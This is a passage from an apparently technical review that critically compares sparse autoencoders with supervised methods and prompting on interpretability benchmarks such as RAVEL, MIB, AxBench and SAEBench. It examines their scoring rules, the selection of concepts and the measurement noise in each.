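Here $h$ is the activation for Paris and $h'$ is the one for Tokyo. Training adjusts $W$ until the swap makes the model output "Japan". The multi-task version also trains $W$ to preserve "French", so it trains on both halves of the benchmark's score. The same paper introduced the benchmark and the multi-task version, which unsurprisingly scored highest.

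These scores look better than they are, because an edit that does nothing would score close to 50 per cent. It would never change the target, but it would leave nearly every other attribute intact. The SAE scored about the same. Its edits may well have had some effect, since a cause score of 60 and an isolation score of 37 give the same average as 0 and 97, but we can't tell these cases apart from the average alone. Huang and colleagues found that swapping more features generally raises the cause score and lowers the isolation score.

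The SAE was also at a disadvantage. It had only 16,384 features, and a classifier chose the ones that best predicted an attribute, while DAS and the mask over neurons learned from the effects of the swaps. As Huang and colleagues describe the procedure, they also edited the SAE's reconstruction without adding the reconstruction error back, which lost information that the other methods keep.

None of the five supervised methods could properly separate a city's country from its language (for Paris, France from French), or its latitude from its longitude. They could separate language from continent. The model may not store country and language separately, in which case an SAE's failure to separate them accurately reflects the model. Without the supervised results, the failure would have looked like a fault of the SAE alone.

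RAVEL's standard for a good edit is also odd from a user's point of view. It fails an edit that moves Paris to Japan if the continent changes too, although Paris should presumably no longer be in Europe and RippleEdits would require that update. This standard suits RAVEL's purpose, which is to find out whether the model stores the attributes separately, but the scores are weak evidence of how well a method would correct an outdated fact.

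### SAE features against single neurons

In RAVEL's first comparison, the SAE and the mask over neurons differed both in their features and in how the researchers selected them. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used the same selection method for both. They tested whether each of four publicly available SAEs could change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse.

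For each SAE, they learned a binary mask that selects which features to swap, training it so that the swaps produce the right answers. Neurons, the individual numbers in the activation vector, served as the baseline, and DAS as the ceiling. The SAEs struggled to match the neurons, and none came close to DAS.

The comparison with neurons is more informative because the model already has neurons, while an SAE takes a lot of computing time to train and is meant to provide better units. If it doesn't, training it hasn't helped with this particular edit. Chaudhary and Geiger tested only GPT-2 small and one pair of attributes, though, and their title rightly limits the claim to open-source SAEs.

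### MIB and its held-back data

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison on more tasks and larger models. It has two tracks. One is for finding which parts of a model carry out a task, and the other, the causal-variable track, is for finding where a model keeps a given variable. The causal-variable track includes the name-swapping task, three of RAVEL's city attributes, addition and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

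For each task, the benchmark specifies a small algorithm that the model might be following. In addition, one variable is whether to carry the one. Take "17 + 25" as the original input and "30 + 47" as the other:

1. In 17 + 25, the last digits add up to 12, so the algorithm carries a one and gets 42.
2. In 30 + 47, the last digits add up to 7, so it carries nothing.
3. With the carry from the second sum put into the first, the algorithm gets 32.
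4. The method under test swaps the features it has matched to the carry. If the language model now also answers 32, the match counts as a success.

MIB supplies training data, validation data for tuning, a public test set and a private one. To get a score on the private set, researchers upload their method for converting activations into features and back, along with a list of the features they matched to the variable, and the benchmark's software runs the test. The private name-swapping prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Researchers never see the private examples, so they can't tune their methods to them. They do know the tasks and the scoring rule, so a method can still train directly on the quantity the benchmark measures, as DAS does.

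The table shows the percentage of successful swaps for Llama 3.1 8B. The first figure is the average over layers, and the one in brackets is for the best layer. Masks select the neurons, principal components and SAE features in the same way.

| Method | City's country | City's language | Position of the right answer | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
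| Principal components | 48 (54) | 53 (57) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 50 (57) | 55 (57) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 47 (53) | 47 (57) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |

SAE features do worse than neurons in every column. The gaps are small on the city attributes, where half of the questions are about something the edit should not change, so making no edit would again score about 50. The difference is clearest on multiple-choice questions, where the variable is the position of the right answer among four options. SAE features score an average of 8 points below neurons and 19 below DAS on these questions.

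These results support Mueller and colleagues' conclusion that SAE features are no better than neurons. But on the city attributes, SAE features average slightly above principal components for both models tested, so Mueller and colleagues overstate their case when they call SAE features the worst choice apart from swapping the whole activation.

The SAEs were public ones for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and Mueller and colleagues didn't tune any of the baselines exhaustively. They also report no SAE result for the name-swapping task, on which Makelov and colleagues found SAEs that came close to the ceiling. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. The public SAEs in MIB do poorly, as did those Makelov and colleagues trained on general text, and the good results come from SAEs trained for the task.

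### How high is the ceiling?

DAS can be improved on. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on a competition that invited outside teams to submit methods to MIB. The only team in the causal-variable track submitted two extensions of DAS that add non-linear functions. On Llama 3.1, both raised the average for a city's country from 58 to 70 and for its language from 63 to 72. Nobody entered an SAE, so the competition didn't show how well SAE supporters could do with one on held-back data.

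However, a higher score isn't always a better ceiling. A sufficiently flexible method could learn to work out the country itself from whatever the activation contains, and so succeed even if the model has no country variable. Arad and colleagues raise this concern about the non-linear methods and call for more controls. Testing on new cities doesn't rule it out, since the method could compute their countries too.

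The averages in Makelov and colleagues' dictionary leave much less room for this, but they could also underestimate the best possible score if the model stores an attribute in a more complicated way. The safest reading of a supervised score is that an edit at least this good exists. It doesn't prove that no better edit exists, or that the model organises its knowledge in the same way.

### Methods that get the labels

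DAS trains on what MIB measures, while SAEs train on reconstruction, and Mueller and colleagues call it "not surprising" that DAS does best. A defender of SAEs can also object to the variables. Makelov and colleagues point out that the attributes in tests like RAVEL make sense to people but may not match the ones the model uses, and they accept that a milder form of this criticism applies to their own work. For example, DAS averaged 31 per cent on the carry variable in Gemma 2 and no method did better than chance, so that model may have no carry variable.

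But an engineer with a target in mind usually has labels or can get them. Anyone who wants a model to place Paris in Japan already knows which country Paris is in, and a table of cities and countries is easy to get. DAS may not need many labels either. The simpler multiple-choice task has only 110 training examples, and with those DAS beat the SAE features by a wide margin. The SAEs needed labels too, since the researchers in all of these studies used labelled prompts to choose the features.

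For edits to known variables, the reply seems right to me as engineering, and on this evidence DAS or even a mask over neurons is the better tool. The reply is weaker when nobody can produce reliable labels. For example, an engineer might want to change whether a model suspects that it is being tested. No table lists the prompts that the model suspects are tests, and labels guessed from the wording could yield a direction for test-like wording instead. An SAE might help there, or in discovering concepts nobody has listed, but a benchmark made of cities and names can't show whether it would.

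The neuron results are harder to explain away, because neurons, like SAE features, don't come from labelled training. MIB uses the same labels to choose which neurons or SAE features to swap, and the neurons still do better on most of the variables. A defender of SAEs would have to argue that the public SAEs are poorly trained or that the variables are wrong. Makelov and colleagues' second attempt makes poor training a plausible explanation, and a good way to check would be to train a top-k SAE on general text and test it on MIB's private data.

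## AxBench: steering targets taken from SAE labels

Edits involving cities and names are easy to test cleanly, but people who steer a chatbot usually want something looser, such as a cheerful tone or more talk about baseball. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on requests of this kind. They took their long list of concepts from the labels of SAE features. SAEs did badly on the benchmark, even though such a list might be expected to favor them. Two later papers report much higher scores for SAEs, but both changed which concepts were included in the scoring.

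### From a feature label to a test

The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. The labels come from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, and language models wrote most of them (GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini). Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of four places: layers 10 and 20 of the model with 2 billion parameters, and layers 20 and 31 of the one with 9 billion. They then made the data for each concept in four steps:

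1. GPT-4o mini decides whether the concept belongs to ordinary text, code or mathematics, and the software draws 72 instructions of that kind.
2. GPT-4o mini answers each instruction and works the concept into its answer. These are the positive examples.
3. The Gemma model answers 72 other instructions in its normal way. These are the negative examples, and every concept uses the same ones.
4. For the detection test, GPT-4o mini writes new positive examples and also some hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense. If the concept were river banks, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money.

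The 144 training examples cost less than one US cent per concept.

In the detection test, each method scores every text for how strongly the concept is present. The methods are then compared by area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

For the steering test, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of requests to chatbots. The model answered each one at 14 steering strengths. The researchers used five of the instructions to pick the best strength and the other five to compute the final score. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength to set, so they didn't need the selection step.

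GPT-4o mini then graded each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The instruction grade is more lenient than it sounds. Under the grading prompt, the judge considers only the reply's topic and disregards how informative it is, so a useless reply can still get a 2 if it is on topic.

In one example, the instruction was to explain natural selection and the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". With SAE steering, the 9-billion-parameter model began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and went on to praise the participants for their energy. The judge gave it 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, so its score was

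$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{2}} = 1.2$$

Prompting got grades of 1, 2 and 2 on the same request, for an overall score of 1.5. Another method, with its strength set too low, produced a decent explanation that wasn't cheerful. Its grades were 0, 2 and 1, and the zero made its overall score 0. This is why the averages on AxBench look so low. If every reply scored either 0 or 1.2, an average of 0.165 would mean that about one reply in seven succeeded.

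### What the methods scored

Wu and colleagues also entered a method of their own, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning). Like difference-in-means, it ends up with one direction $w$ per concept, but it finds the direction by training. For a text with activations $h_1, h_2, \dots$, it changes each activation to

$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \mathrm{ReLU}(h_j \cdot w)\Big)\, w$$

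The sum is over the $k$ tokens whose activations have the largest components along $w$. Training adjusts $w$ to make the changed model more likely to write the positive examples, with a penalty on activity at the remaining tokens. The same direction must therefore work both for detecting the concept and for making the model produce it.

The table gives averages over the four places.

| Method | Use of the training examples | Detection | Steering |
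|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None; GPT-4o mini writes the steering prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes on the positives | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature that has the label | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | Picks the best detector | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
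| Word counts | Trains a classifier on the words alone | 0.914 | – |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAEs. Its lead was larger on the bigger model, because its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the bigger one, while the SAEs' score hardly changed.

The paper's subtitle says that "even simple baselines" outperform SAEs, which is true of only some of them. The linear probe and three other ways of finding a direction steered worse than the SAEs. Testing only those four baselines could have led to the opposite conclusion, even with the same concepts and judge. Difference-in-means did better than the SAE, but its lead is narrower than the averages suggest. Compared concept by concept, with ties counted as half a win, it beat the SAE 58.7 per cent of the time, and only 52.2 per cent at layer 31 of the larger model.

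The two SAE rows are the most informative. In the first, Wu and colleagues used the feature that the label came from. In the second, they used the 144 examples to find whichever feature best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. The detection gain shows that for many concepts the SAE did contain a good detector, but the label was attached to a different feature.

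### How the concept list helps SAEs and hurts them

AxBench's concept list helps SAEs by giving them complete coverage. The concepts come from SAE feature labels, so each one has a feature assigned to it, and a concept that the SAE failed to learn can't appear. In Claude 3 Sonnet, about 40 per cent of the London boroughs had no known feature. Someone who brought their own list to AxBench would presumably find gaps too, while difference-in-means works for any concept that people can write examples of.

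The list puts SAEs at a disadvantage because its labels are poor. Typical ones are "Layout attributes in a UI design context" and "Statements about the nature and condition of entities". Few people would want to steer a chatbot towards these. Wu and colleagues say that automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss higher-level abstractions, and that this at least partly explains the SAEs' poor results.

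A wrong label also lowers the SAE's score more than other methods' scores. Suppose a feature responds to legal contracts but is labelled "rental services". Every other method uses the label, or examples written from it, so it steers the model towards rental services. The SAE steers the model towards contracts, and the judge gives the output a 0 for the concept. In effect, the steering test measures the SAE and its labels together.

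Bad labels can't fully explain the SAEs' poor steering, though, because choosing a much better detector didn't change the steering score. Either good detectors are often poor at steering, or something else in the set-up lowered the SAEs' scores. One possible cause, a mismatch between model versions, probably mattered little. The SAEs for the smaller model were trained on its base version, whereas the tests steered the instruction-tuned version. But the SAEs did about as badly on the larger model, for which Wu and colleagues took labels from an SAE for the instruction-tuned version.

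### GPT-4o mini as author and judge

GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training examples, the positives and hard negatives in the detection test, the steering prompts, and some of the labels. It also graded the replies. A method trained on its text may learn its writing habits along with the concept. Gemma wrote the negative training examples, so a direction that separates them from the positives may partly capture differences in how the two models write.

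The word-count baseline doesn't use the model's activations, yet its detection score was 0.914, level with the SAE features chosen with labelled data. Wu and colleagues included it because it exploits statistical biases in generated text. The hard negatives remove part of this shortcut, since GPT-4o mini wrote those as well. But a method still seems to need little more than the right vocabulary to score above 0.9, and the small differences between the leading methods shouldn't carry much weight.

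It is less clear that the shared author inflates the steering scores. ReFT-r1 and the fine-tuned models do learn to reproduce text written by the model that grades them. But a simpler method, which also trains a direction to make the positive examples more likely, scored 0.026, the lowest of all, so training on that text clearly isn't enough for a high score.

Wu and colleagues tuned the methods somewhat unevenly. For methods that can both detect and steer, they chose the training settings by detection score, using ten concepts that also appear in the main test. Those ten are too few of the 500 to distort the averages much. Tuning a steering method for detection is a bigger concern, and it may partly explain why the linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst at steering.

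The same team designed ReFT-r1 and the benchmark that tests it, as with ROME and CounterFact. This doesn't affect the comparison between SAEs and prompting, since the team invented neither, and they reported that their own method lost to prompting. They also let others submit results. On a later version of the leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain, a method called HyperSteer beats prompting by 0.014 (0.917 to 0.903) on the two of the four places where it has results. The gap between their leaderboard averages is larger, at 0.023, because prompting's average of 0.894 covers all four places.

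### Output scores: choosing features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that a feature can be good at detection but bad at steering because some features mainly respond to a pattern in the input, while others mainly push the model towards certain words. One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary". When the researchers turned it up hard, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 favours the word "hair". When they turned it up, the model continued "She saw a" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

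Labels usually describe the texts that activate a feature, which says little about the second job. Arad and colleagues therefore calculate an output score:

1. Pass the feature's direction straight to the model's output layer, a technique called the logit lens, and keep the 20 tokens it favours most.
2. Run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up strongly.
3. Find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among all the tokens in the model's vocabulary $V$. With $r$ as its rank and $p$ as its probability, compute

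$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

4. Subtract the same quantity for the model without steering.

The "hair" feature scores 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. The calculation takes about six seconds per feature and needs no labelled texts. In a random sample of 100 features from every layer, a cut-off of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of them. Most high-scoring features were in the later layers.

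Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on the 9-billion-parameter model, keeping only features above a given output score. The table shows the steering scores.

| Run | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
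| ReFT-r1, original AxBench result | 0.630 | 0.401 |

They attribute a two- to threefold improvement to selecting the right features, but the second row, which involves no selection, is already well above the first. At layer 31, rerunning the test accounted for 0.247 of the 0.330 rise in score, or three quarters. At layer 20, it accounted for a bit under a third.

The rerun used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o mini, and it used new instructions because Wu and colleagues hadn't released theirs. Arad and colleagues mention the instructions and the instability of language-model judges as possible reasons for the higher scores. They don't mention the order of averaging, which may matter as much. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the grades for each reply and then averages over the replies, while Arad and colleagues average each grade over the replies first and then take the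 harmonic mean.

Suppose a method gives two replies. One expresses the concept strongly but ignores the instruction, with grades of 2, 0 and 2. The other follows the instruction but lacks the concept, with grades of 0, 2 and 2. Under the original rule both replies score 0, so the method scores 0. Under the new rule the average grades are 1, 1 and 2, and the method scores 1.2 although neither reply is acceptable. The new rule can never give a lower score than the original, and it raises the score most when a method alternates between too much steering and too little.

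The other methods' scores come from the original paper and reflect its judge and order of averaging. The claim that SAEs lead the other activation-based methods at layer 31, with 0.470 against ReFT-r1's 0.401, therefore doesn't rest on a like-for-like comparison. Arad and colleagues also say that at layer 20 SAEs reach 90.7 per cent of the best such method's score. That percentage is consistent with a comparison to LoRA's 0.602. Compared with ReFT-r1's 0.630, it would be 87 per cent.

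Filtering also removes concepts from the test, so the SAE's average covers only the features that pass, while the other methods' averages cover all 500 concepts. If half of the concepts passed a filter and the rest were scored zero, the SAE's average would fall from 0.546 to 0.273, slightly below the 0.293 for using every feature. The AxBench leaderboard lists the filtered result next to scores for all the concepts, and only the word "filtered" marks the difference.

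The filter seems to work. Within the rerun, where the judge and the rules stayed the same, the strictest cut-off raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20. Knowing in advance which features will steer is useful if you can use another method for the rest. But we can't tell from these scores whether the filter finds better features or easier concepts. Features that pass have directions that favour particular words, and a concept like "hair" is probably easy for every method. Running ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means on only the surviving concepts would answer this.

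### A rebuttal with new labels

Jørgensen and Hansen went further in May 2026 and replaced the labels altogether. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, question-and-answer sites on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own posts. For each forum they proceeded as follows:

1. For every feature and every post, compute the share of tokens on which the feature is active. The feature picks out the post if the share exceeds a threshold.
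2. Compare the posts that a feature picks out with the posts that carry a tag, and score the match:

$$F1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}$$

3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 pairs of feature and tag with the best match.

$TP$ is the number of tagged posts that the feature picks out, $FN$ the number of tagged posts it misses, and $FP$ the number of untagged posts it picks out. With $c = 1$ this is the ordinary F1 score. Jørgensen and Hansen set $c$ so that false positives weigh heavily. For a tag on 1 per cent of posts, each false positive counts about ten times.

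The new labels are words like "China", "alcohol" and "dinosaur". With the dinosaur feature clamped, Gemma 2 9B suggested "Jurassic Jigs" and "Dino-Mites" as names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. On several forums, the average score came close to what Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA.

Some of the checks in this paper are better than those in the earlier rerun. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features under their old Neuronpedia labels and got results largely consistent with AxBench's. So their set-up didn't raise the scores by itself, and the gain must come from the choice of features and labels. They tuned their procedure on one layer and seven of the forums, then applied it to another layer and four held-out forums. The selected features still steered better than random ones when given back their old labels, so simpler wording explains only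 part of the gain.

Jørgensen and Hansen's explanation for the gap is less convincing. They say that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features, whereas they themselves set it separately for each pair. But Wu and colleagues write in the AxBench paper that they chose the strength "for each method independently for every concept". Jørgensen and Hansen also set the strength individually for the random features and got about the original score, which suggests that individual strengths don't explain the gap.

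The larger problem is how they chose the concepts. AxBench samples from all the labelled features, including the bad ones. Here, a forum may have hundreds of tags, but a tag is included only if some SAE feature matches it unusually well. This excludes the tags that the SAE represents poorly before any steering is tested. The method is a good way to find out whether well-matched features can steer, but its score can't be compared with LoRA's.

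LoRA's score also comes from different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen took it from Wu and colleagues, who had measured it on labels such as "Layout attributes in a UI design context", instead of training LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. They did run prompting on the new tags, and it scored clearly higher than it had on the old labels. LoRA would probably improve as well, since a tag like "dinosaur" is a simpler target for any method. The paper therefore shows that SAEs on their best concepts do about as well as LoRA did on harder ones.

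The fair comparison in the paper is with prompting, because both methods had the same labels and the same 20 instructions. Prompting had the better overall score, as Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge. Judged on the concept grade alone, the clamped features put the concept into the text about as well as a prompt did, but they did more harm to fluency or to the answer itself. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage", which they think makes it less useful in a product than in research.

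They also found replies that the judge had marked too harshly. With a "spain" feature, the model wrote code with comments in Spanish and got 0 for the concept. In another reply, it drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth through exercise, and got 0 for "training". Such mistakes probably lowered the scores of SAEs more than those of prompting, since a prompt usually makes the model name the concept outright. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher grades than the judge on some scales, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

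In the appendix, the same procedure failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different public collection of SAEs. So for now, the rebuttal applies to only one model and one family of SAEs.

### Giving the rivals the same labels

An SAE trains without labels, but both the improved detection score in AxBench and the rebuttal depend on labelled texts to choose the features. Christopher Potts, one of AxBench's authors, complains that supervision tends to creep into SAE research, on a Stanford page where he annotates a rap song he wrote in reply to the rebuttal in June 2026. He also asks about the concepts that never emerge from an SAE's training. Nobody can tell from the SAE whether the model lacks these concepts or the SAE missed them, and the only remedy within the method is to train another SAE.

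Potts estimates that the computing time to train all of Gemma Scope would cost between $210,000 and $350,000. At AxBench's prices, the training texts for 16,000 concepts cost about $130. The comparison is unfair to SAEs, because AxBench used only a few of Gemma Scope's SAEs and the $130 excludes the cost of training anything on the texts. Still, it suggests that once labelled examples exist, the baselines should include a method that uses them directly.

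The obvious baseline for the rebuttal is therefore difference-in-means on the same Stack Exchange posts, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run it. Every tag had at least 50 posts, close to the 72 positive examples per concept in AxBench.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, ran a comparison much closer to this. They used three tasks defined independently of SAE labels: handling conflicts between the prompt and what the model has learned, changing the sentiment of a text, and making a text less toxic. Every method computed its direction from pairs of good and bad outputs. The table shows success rates in per cent, where SAE steering used the features whose average activation differed most between the good and bad outputs.

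| Model and task | No steering | Difference-in-means | Linear probe | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 73.8 |

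SAE features beat difference-in-means in five of the six rows, sometimes by a wide margin. This is better evidence for SAEs than either of the improved AxBench scores, because neither the tasks nor the labels favoured them. But Liu and colleagues didn't include a prompt as a baseline, and on the sentiment task with Llama the SAE features also produced less fluent text.

AxBench and the rebuttal steer along a single labelled feature, whereas Liu and colleagues add up many features, each weighted by its average activation. Their exploratory runs used between 100 and 1,500 features. The result resembles a difference-in-means direction from which the SAE has filtered out some of the noise. This may well be a good use of an SAE, but no single label describes the edit, so a user could no longer tell in advance from a label what it is supposed to do.

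## SAEBench: concept-removal scores and whether they can be trusted

AxBench tests whether a method can add a concept to a model's output. *SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, collects eight measures for comparing SAEs, two of which test how well a concept can be removed. Both are based on the 2024 paper by Marks and colleagues that Casper praised for using a task nobody had cherry-picked. The task was a good choice, but automating it changed what it measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) advises researchers to avoid both scores.

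### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier may learn profession, gender or a mixture of the two. Marks and colleagues repair such a classifier with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming):

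1. Train a linear classifier on the language model's activations for the biased biographies.
2. Find the SAE features that affect its answers most.
3. Have a person read what each feature responds to and mark the ones that have nothing to do with profession, such as a feature for female pronouns.
4. Set the marked features to zero and run the classifier again.
5. Test it on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

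The balanced set reveals that the biased classifier relies on a mixture of profession and gender cues. The two cues agree for male professors and female nurses. They conflict for female professors and male nurses, who make up half the set, so any answer there is right about one cue and wrong about the other. The classifier's accuracies on profession and gender therefore average at most 75 per cent.

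In the original setting with the small model Pythia-70M, sixteen SAEs raised accuracy on profession from 59 to 88 per cent. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, got 90 per cent with a single top-k SAE.

### Replacing the person with labels

Nobody can read features by hand for hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues first gave the job to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which agreed only moderately with their own ratings (Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also offered a faster version with no judge, and SAEBench uses this approach. It trains a second classifier to detect gender and gives each feature a score:

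$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{pos} - \bar{a}_{neg})$$

Here $d$ is the feature's direction, $P$ is the gender classifier's weight vector, and the bracket is the feature's average activation on women's biographies minus its average on men's. If $d \cdot P$ is 0.5 and the averages are 4 and 1, the feature scores 1.5. A feature with equal averages scores 0. The software then zeroes the $N$ features with the largest absolute scores.

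Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81, so the shortcut roughly preserves the ranking of SAEs. But the shortcut needs gender labels, and SHIFT was interesting because it needed no labels that separate gender from profession. As Karvonen and colleagues note, Marks and colleagues had used this kind of selection only as an upper bound. With such labels, one can also use methods designed to erase a labelled concept, such as LEACE. The automatic scores don't compare SAEs with these methods, so they can show which SAE is better at removal but not whether an SAE is the right tool. SAEBench acknowledges that other methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks.

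### Two formulas

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) measures how much of the damage from the biased training data the edit repairs:

$$SCR = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

All three accuracies are for the intended cue on the balanced set. $A_{base}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{abl}$ is the same classifier's accuracy after the edit, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended cue. If they are 60, 74 and 95 per cent, the edit recovers 14 of a possible 35 percentage points and scores 0.4.

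SCR needs texts with two labels each. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) needs only one, so it works on more datasets. It trains a classifier for each of $m$ classes, removes the features that matter most to one class, and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse:

$$TPP = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\Big[(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \neq i}(A_j - A_{i,j})\Big]$$

$A_j$ is the accuracy of the classifier for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the removal of the features chosen for class $i$. Suppose removing the nurse features costs the nurse classifier 20 points and the classifiers for three other professions 1, 2 and 3 points. The score for nurses is 20 − 2 = 18 points, or 0.18, and TPP averages this over the classes. (This version follows Chanin's description. The formula printed in 2024 uses maxima and would give a good SAE a negative score.)

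An edit that does nothing scores 0 on both measures, which makes them easier to interpret than RAVEL, where it scores about 50 per cent.

### Two datasets and a handful of pairs

SCR uses two datasets: biographies labelled by profession and gender, and Amazon reviews labelled by product category and sentiment. The 2024 paper lists six pairs, two of professions (professor and nurse, architect and journalist) and four of product categories, such as books paired with CDs and vinyl. Chanin counts eight sub-tasks in the SAEBench version. TPP also uses two datasets, with groups of classes such as four professions.

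Karvonen and colleagues kept a pair only if the biased classifier reached at least 60 per cent accuracy on both cues. The rule doesn't depend on any SAE, and it is sensible because a classifier that ignores gender leaves nothing to remove. But how much the classifier relies on each cue depends on the language model and the training settings. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, the classifiers relied mostly on profession, so the researchers removed profession to improve gender detection. With a large batch size, accuracy on gender fell below 55 per cent, which left hardly any gender signal.

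The number of features to remove, $N$, was also a judgement call. Karvonen and colleagues raised $N$ until the SAEs' scores differed significantly, and they call choosing the best $N$ an open problem. SAEBench reports results for between 5 and 500 features and uses 20 for its main comparisons.

SAEBench used these measures to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, learns several nested dictionaries at once so that a small part of the dictionary can reconstruct the activation by itself. Matryoshka SAEs did best on SCR, although they reconstruct activations slightly worse than some other designs.

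### Five runs on one SAE

Chanin is one of SAEBench's many authors, so the criticism comes partly from inside the project. He first ran each measure five times on the same SAE, with a different random seed each time. Because the SAE doesn't change between runs, any difference in the score is measurement noise.

If the standard deviation over the five runs is $s$, the difference between two SAEs with one run each has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin multiplies by 2.78, the value for a 95 per cent test with so few runs:

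$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

This is the minimum reliable difference, and a smaller gap between two SAEs could easily be due to chance. The table gives Chanin's results for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features. Variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Measure | Mean | Variation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
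| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

TPP with 50 features is nearly useless for comparing two SAEs on one run each, because they would have to differ by almost the whole score to be told apart. However, the 23 per cent variation was the largest among the four SAEs that Chanin tested at this setting. The others varied by 18, 7.3 and 5.7 per cent.

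Repeating the measurement helps. By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs per SAE lowers the minimum reliable difference from 3.93 to about 2.3 times $s$. (His paper gives 1.6, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

The two probing rows test how well a classifier can detect a concept from a single SAE feature. The version with 113 datasets was added to SAEBench later and is based on the same study in which SAE classifiers did no better than classifiers on the model's activations. It also chooses the classifier's settings by cross-validation. Chanin thinks the extra datasets and the cross-validation both help make it the most reliable measure he tested. More data could improve SCR and TPP much more, since they use only two datasets each.

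SAEBench warns that the small number of labelled concepts makes some of its measures noisy, but it still reports clear differences in SCR, with Matryoshka-type designs ahead by 30 to 40 per cent. Noise between runs doesn't overturn that result, because the smallest reliable difference in SCR with 20 features is about 12 per cent of the score. Karvonen and colleagues also advise training each design at several levels of sparsity, so that a single lucky run is less likely to decide the comparison.

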